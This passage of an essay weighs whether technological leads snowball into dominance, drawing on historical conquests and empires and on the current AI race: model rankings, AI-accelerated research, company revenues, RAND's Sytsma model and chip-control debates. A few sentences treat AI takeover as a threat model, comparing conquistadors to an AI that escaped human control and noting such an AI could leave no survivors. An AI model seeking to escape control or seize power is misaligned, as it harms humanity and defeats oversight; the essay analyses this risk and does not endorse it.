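Kokotajlo ran into this problem while preparing a follow-up to his 2019 essay. He asked on LessWrong, *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?* People suggested Google's search engine, stealth aircraft, NASA's Moon landings and Xerox PARC, the laboratory that developed much of the personal computer in the 1970s. One of them observed that it is often hard to tell being far ahead from being "off on a weird tangent". PARC was far ahead, but it lost its lead once other companies were mass-producing personal computers, because its researchers could no longer have better machines than anybody could buy.

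Kokotajlo had said that solid statistics would be best, but the replies were examples. Because the request was for long leads, the replies show that long leads exist but not how common they are, which is the same problem Geddes described.

The outcome can also be hard to classify. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb seems not to have produced dominance, but a commenter in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but chose not to. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American government, favoured a preventive war. A participant in Grace's reading group noted, however, that the Soviet Union had survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, so losing a few cities might not have made it surrender. If the commenter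 is right, the United States did not become dominant because it held back, so the case is weak evidence about how large a lead has to be.

The apparent rate of success depends on which of these groups we choose.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Ended in dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A region | Abbasid caliphate, Song China, Western Europe | 1 of 3, over most of the world |
| A single country | Venice, Portugal, Dutch Republic, Britain | 0 of 4 |
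| A technology race | The four in the table above | 0 of 4 |
| A small expedition in the 1500s | Mexico, Peru, Indian Ocean ports, Florida, southern China | 2 or 3 of 5, each over one region |

None of these is a random sample, and four or five cases would be too few anyway. Even so, an AI takeover will seem far-fetched to someone who starts from the second or third row but not to someone who starts from the last.

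Christiano starts from an even broader group, new technologies in general. In a contribution to Grace's notes, he writes that these usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance, before a small group can use them to dominate. He calculates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would only match that of a $10 trillion economy, about an eighth of the world's at the time. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

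That assigns the burden of proof correctly for compounding, but it works less well for seizure, since Cortés didn't have to produce more than the Aztecs to conquer them. The best comparison group therefore depends on the threat. Technology races are a good guide to how far apart AI developers are likely to be, while conquests are a better guide to what an AI system might do if it escaped human control with aims of its own.

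### When one case is enough

A case chosen for its outcome can still show that something is possible. Cortés is a counterexample to the claim that a small force can never take over a society thousands of times its size without overwhelmingly better weapons, even though Kokotajlo chose him for his success and de Soto failed. The example does not show that the same could happen to the whole modern world, which has no single ruler to kidnap and would know far more about an AI than the Aztecs knew about Spain.

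A low chance of snowballing per lead is not very reassuring either if there are many leads. Under the sceptical view in the example above, each lead had a 5 percent chance of snowballing, but the chance of at least one winner in 20 leads was 64 percent. With 50 leads, it would be 92 percent. AI could produce many leads in a short time as companies and countries overtake one another.

A winner that gained control of everybody else could also end the attempts by stopping the others from competing. Europe did some of this. In the 1830s Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, was building cotton mills and a modern army. European powers then made him give up most of his conquests and cut the army to 18,000 men, so we can't count Egypt as a lead that faded by itself.

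Suppose Western Europe was the third of the 20 leads to get its chance, and its victory prevented the other 17 from getting theirs. Two failures followed by a success have a probability of 0.125 if leads snowball half the time and 0.045 if they do so 5 percent of the time. That favours the first view by 2.8 to 1, whereas if the other 19 leads had all genuinely failed, the evidence would favour the second by nearly 20,000 to 1. Most of the faded leads listed earlier ended before Europe dominated the world, so they do count as failures. But the absence of a second global winner after 1800 is very weak evidence that leads rarely snowball, because Europe's dominance stood in the way of another winner.

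Past conquests left plenty of people to write about them, so the fact that no earlier leader took over the world is real evidence against easy snowballing. But an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to record its victory, so anyone counting past AI races will always find that no AI has wiped out humanity, whether the risk in each race was tiny or large.

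## Is any AI leader pulling away now?

No company is clearly pulling away in the quality of its public models. Since 2024 the lead has passed between several American companies, and the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. But the United States has far more computing power and private investment than any other country, and three feedback loops could turn these resources into a growing lead. AI can speed up AI research, revenue can buy more computing power, and wider use can generate data that improves the next model.

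### Who has had the best model

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best public chatbot for about a year after its release in March 2023. Then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. OpenAI regained first place within weeks, Google took over in August 2024, xAI led in February 2025, and Google led again a month later. First place changed hands at least five times in a year.

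The gaps were also small. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the ratings of the two best models differed by 4.9 percent in 2023 and 0.7 percent in 2024. In October 2026, a Chinese model ranked second in the world on another index.

### AI that helps build AI

Europe's closest equivalent to this loop was machinery that helped people make better machinery. In the 1770s the English ironmaster John Wilkinson invented a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine. He then bought one of Watt's first engines to blow air into a blast furnace, which made iron for more machines. But people still had to think of every improvement, and the knowledge soon spread. Wilkinson's brother went to France in 1777 to set up an ironworks for the French government.

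AI might think of the improvements too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the loop is arguably in its early stages, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

It is hard to tell how much faster this makes research. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that AI made them about 50 percent more productive, but people can misjudge this badly. Earlier that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of what they can do now, but it is a good reason to distrust self-estimates.

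Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it speeds up the coding itself. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 68 percent as long as before (60 percent for everything else, plus 8 percent for coding), so it is about 1.5 times faster. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

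Even a large speed-up would widen a lead only if rivals didn't have it. Several companies now have good coding agents and sell them to almost anyone. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own AI research.

### Revenue that buys computing power

The English East India Company had a loop like this. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The taxes helped pay for an army that conquered more land to tax, and by 1803 the army had nearly 200,000 men. But the company's costs grew too, and in 1772 it ran so short of money that it had to ask the British government for a loan.

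Anthropic's finances look a little similar. Its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, citing a securities filing of 2 November. That was twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, but four quarters in a row at the lower rate would still multiply revenue by almost five.

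Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can afford this only if it keeps growing quickly or if investors keep lending it money.

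The loop did not keep the previous leader ahead. OpenAI had the best-known product and earned more than Anthropic in 2024, but Anthropic has since overtaken it in market value. Fortune (2026) mentioned a report in June that OpenAI had missed some internal revenue and user targets, although its finance chief said it was meeting its objectives. A follower can also get money from elsewhere. Google, for example, can pay for AI with its advertising profits.

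### Use that generates data

In Hoffman's account of learning by doing, European armies that constantly used guns found out how to improve them. Likewise, an AI developer can see where its model fails and train the next one on those cases.

The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the share of American businesses with paid AI subscriptions rose from 7 percent in January 2023 to 45 percent about three years later. The United States accounts for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic, so a company can learn from users worldwide even if its own country adopts AI slowly.

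But there is little sign that having the most users is enough to keep a company ahead. ChatGPT had far more users than any other chatbot throughout 2024, yet OpenAI lost first place several times. One reason may be that AI companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so developers learn very little from some of the most valuable work.

### Sytsma's model of a runaway lead

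Three weak loops could still add up to a strong one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report published in February by the research organisation RAND, models how they might combine. Sytsma uses the title phrase for a state in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

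- technology, meaning how good each bloc's AI is;
- deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses it;
- hardware, meaning how much computing infrastructure each has to run it on.

The gaps reinforce one another. Wider use improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and higher income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies and invests, which tends to close all three gaps. The technology gap can also grow by itself if AI improves AI faster than the follower can copy.

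A simplified version with only two gaps shows how a lead can run away even without self-improving AI:

change in technology gap = −0.2 × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = −0.2 × deployment gap + b × technology gap

Here b is the strength of the feedback between the two gaps. Without that feedback, copying would shrink each gap by 20 percent a year. If the gaps start out equal, both shrink by 10 percent a year when b is 0.1 and grow by 10 percent a year when b is 0.3. The lead keeps growing if the feedback is stronger than the copying, which here means b is above 0.2.

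The most important factor in the full model depends on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity, which gives four cases.

| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The lead grows if feedback between technology and use outweighs copying | The lead grows if the leader can build hardware fast enough to escape the shortage |
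| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The lead grows if income, hardware, use and technology gradually reinforce one another |

Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks will be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and counted how often its income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. For that to happen, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten.

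This happened in 2,024 of the 4,000 runs, with the share ranging from 39 to 62 percent depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 1,942 of those runs, or 96 percent, AI was improving itself faster than the follower could copy. The other 82 relied on accumulation alone, 80 mainly through reinvesting income in hardware and only 2 through the loop between use and technology. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

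### What the 4,000 runs depend on

These results depend on how many runs included rapid AI self-improvement, so they do not show a 40 to 60 percent chance of economic dominance. Sytsma drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero means that AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy. Five runs in eight, or about 2,500, therefore had a value above zero. About 78 percent of them ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If only one run in ten had a value above zero, about 13 percent of all runs would have ended in that gap.

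The upper limit of 0.50 is also open to question. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as effective every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If automated research made this four times faster, the extra growth would be 3 × 1.4, or 4.2. Sytsma counted half of that, reasoning that only some software progress matters for the wider economy, and assumed that rivals would copy three quarters of that half. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50.

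This calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower did so at the same time and with equal success, the leader would gain no advantage from it. So far the leading companies have been automating at roughly the same time, which suggests a value well below the top of the range.

Some of the head starts are also large. In the most extreme runs, the leader starts two years ahead, which makes its technology about seven times as good as the follower's before any feedback is counted.

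### Stopping a lead that has already grown

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Under what the report calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and construction. Under ecosystem containment, the follower and its allies keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through procurement rules and technical standards. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

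| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 67% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed against self-improving AI, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Denial did better when the follower acted sooner, but still worked only about a quarter of the time.

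These results are poor partly because the policies are mild. Even the strong version of denial lowers the technology feedback by only 0.06, on a scale that goes up to 0.50, so it rarely turns a growing gap into a shrinking one. A policy that halved the leader's rate of self-improvement might do much better, though it is hard to see how a follower could do that from outside. The results for leads without self-improving AI are more encouraging, but they come from only about 80 runs.

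### Limits of the model

The main model assumes that AI can do all the work people can, reliably and under its owners' control. Sytsma found that a runaway lead would still be possible if AI were an imperfect substitute for people, but better AI would raise income more slowly for as long as human labour remained important.

Each feedback also keeps the same strength throughout a run, however large the gap becomes. In Lucas's model of catch-up growth, by contrast, a follower grows faster the further behind it is. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying intensified as the gap widened, fewer leads would run away, and some of those that did would eventually level off at a very large gap.

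The model also has only two blocs, so no third country can sell chips to the follower, copy the leader or join an alliance against it. And it measures income rather than power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on US-Chinese competition, argues that a country that built artificial general intelligence first would not automatically dominate the other. It would still have to find valuable tasks that AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth and military strength.

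### More computing power, but not much more time

If we compare countries instead of companies, the United States has a very large lead in resources. The Council of Economic Advisers counts $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. It credits the United States with 154 of the 331 large AI systems worldwide and about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025.

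Some of these figures exaggerate the gap. The computing figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing power. The investment figures leave out government spending, and the Chinese government spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. But few people dispute that the United States has far more computing power.

The United States leads in AI, but its lead is surprisingly short. The council itself calls the gap between different countries' best models "relatively small". It cites a Microsoft report that found only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200. Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind the United States.

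The computing power developers use to train a leading model has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If China has a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and each country uses the same share of its total for its best model, then computing power alone would put China about 20 months behind. The measured lag of the best Chinese models is closer to three months.

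The difference probably has several causes. American computing power is divided among competing companies, and much of it serves customers. Chinese developers rent American chips abroad and can copy published ideas or train on the outputs of American models.

The same calculation helps distinguish a durable lead from a snowballing one. If the American advantage in computing power stayed at ten to one, the lag would stay at 20 months, however large both totals became. It would grow by six months each time the ratio doubled.

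### The case that a lead can last

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says Chinese developers have stayed close only because they get around chip controls and copy American models. If governments stopped both, the American advantage in computing power would start to matter. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments and discover more improvements. Better models would then do more of the research.

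The estimate of 20 months above falls within Anthropic's range, so a lead of that size is plausible if governments could stop the copying. Anthropic also gives some evidence that the ratio is rising. It cites an analysis of company plans that puts the total computing power of the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, which would double the ratio from 25 to 50. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, their lag should grow by about six months.

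Enforcement is the weak point. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, which suggests that there is a lot of smuggling to stop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back some of its competitors. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

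### The case that leads fade

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads last for months and that governments should not give up safety rules to gain one. Its main evidence is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The ratings work much like chess ratings. The January 2024 lead was roughly 110 points, enough for the American model to win about 65 percent of the votes between the two. The February 2025 lead was enough to win about 53 percent.

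Abiri gives several reasons for this:

- AI gets cheaper very quickly. The price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024.
- Developers give a lot away. In 2023 about two thirds of new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, were open-source.
- Researchers change jobs and countries. In 2022, 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China.
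- Shortages encourage efficiency. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on training a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, while American competitors were spending roughly $100 million. Abiri notes, however, that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

These are good reasons to expect followers to reach the leader's present level quickly, but weaker reasons to expect them to reach its next level, because the leader can use more efficient methods too. If a discovery makes training ten times more efficient for everyone, a company with ten times more computing power than its rivals still has the same relative advantage.

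Some of the narrowing may also come from the tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But the gap on any exam has to shrink as both models approach full marks. Two models that score 99 and 98 percent on an easy exam may be far apart on a harder one.

Abiri and Anthropic disagree less about the past than about what would happen if copying became harder and how much a lead of a few months is worth. Abiri doubts that such a short lead could justify dropping safety rules. Anthropic points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used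 it to break into American infrastructure.

Even a large lead could be brief if a rival steals the leader's model. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would wipe out any advantage, but they worry that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

### Evidence that would settle it

The new American restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies is a useful test of Anthropic's claim that access to American chips kept Chinese developers close. If the restriction works and the Chinese lag grows from about three months towards a year, Anthropic is probably right. If the lag stays the same even though Chinese developers have much less computing power, that would support Abiri. It may take a year or more to find out, because the restriction has little effect on models already in training.

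A longer lag would show that the lead was snowballing only if the lag kept growing after the ratio of computing power had stopped changing. That would suggest that the leader's AI was improving its research faster than its rival's was.

The contest between American companies is a cleaner test of self-improving AI, because they can all buy advanced chips and hire from one another. One sign would be a company holding on to first place. If three companies were equally good, the chance that the same one would come first in four separate rounds of new models is 1 in 27, and the chance for six rounds is 1 in 243. A long run at the top would show that one company had an advantage. To show that the advantage was growing, we would also need to see its lead, measured in months, get longer.

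A company could measure the research loop directly by giving some of its teams the newest model and others last year's, then comparing how long they took to solve similar problems. If several companies published such results, outsiders could see whether one was getting much more from AI than the others. For the revenue loop, the most useful figure is each company's share of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic's revenue could double without giving it any advantage if its competitors' spending doubled too.

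Comparisons between models also have to include unreleased ones, because a company that was pulling away might not release its best model. The public rankings could then stay close while the true gap grew.
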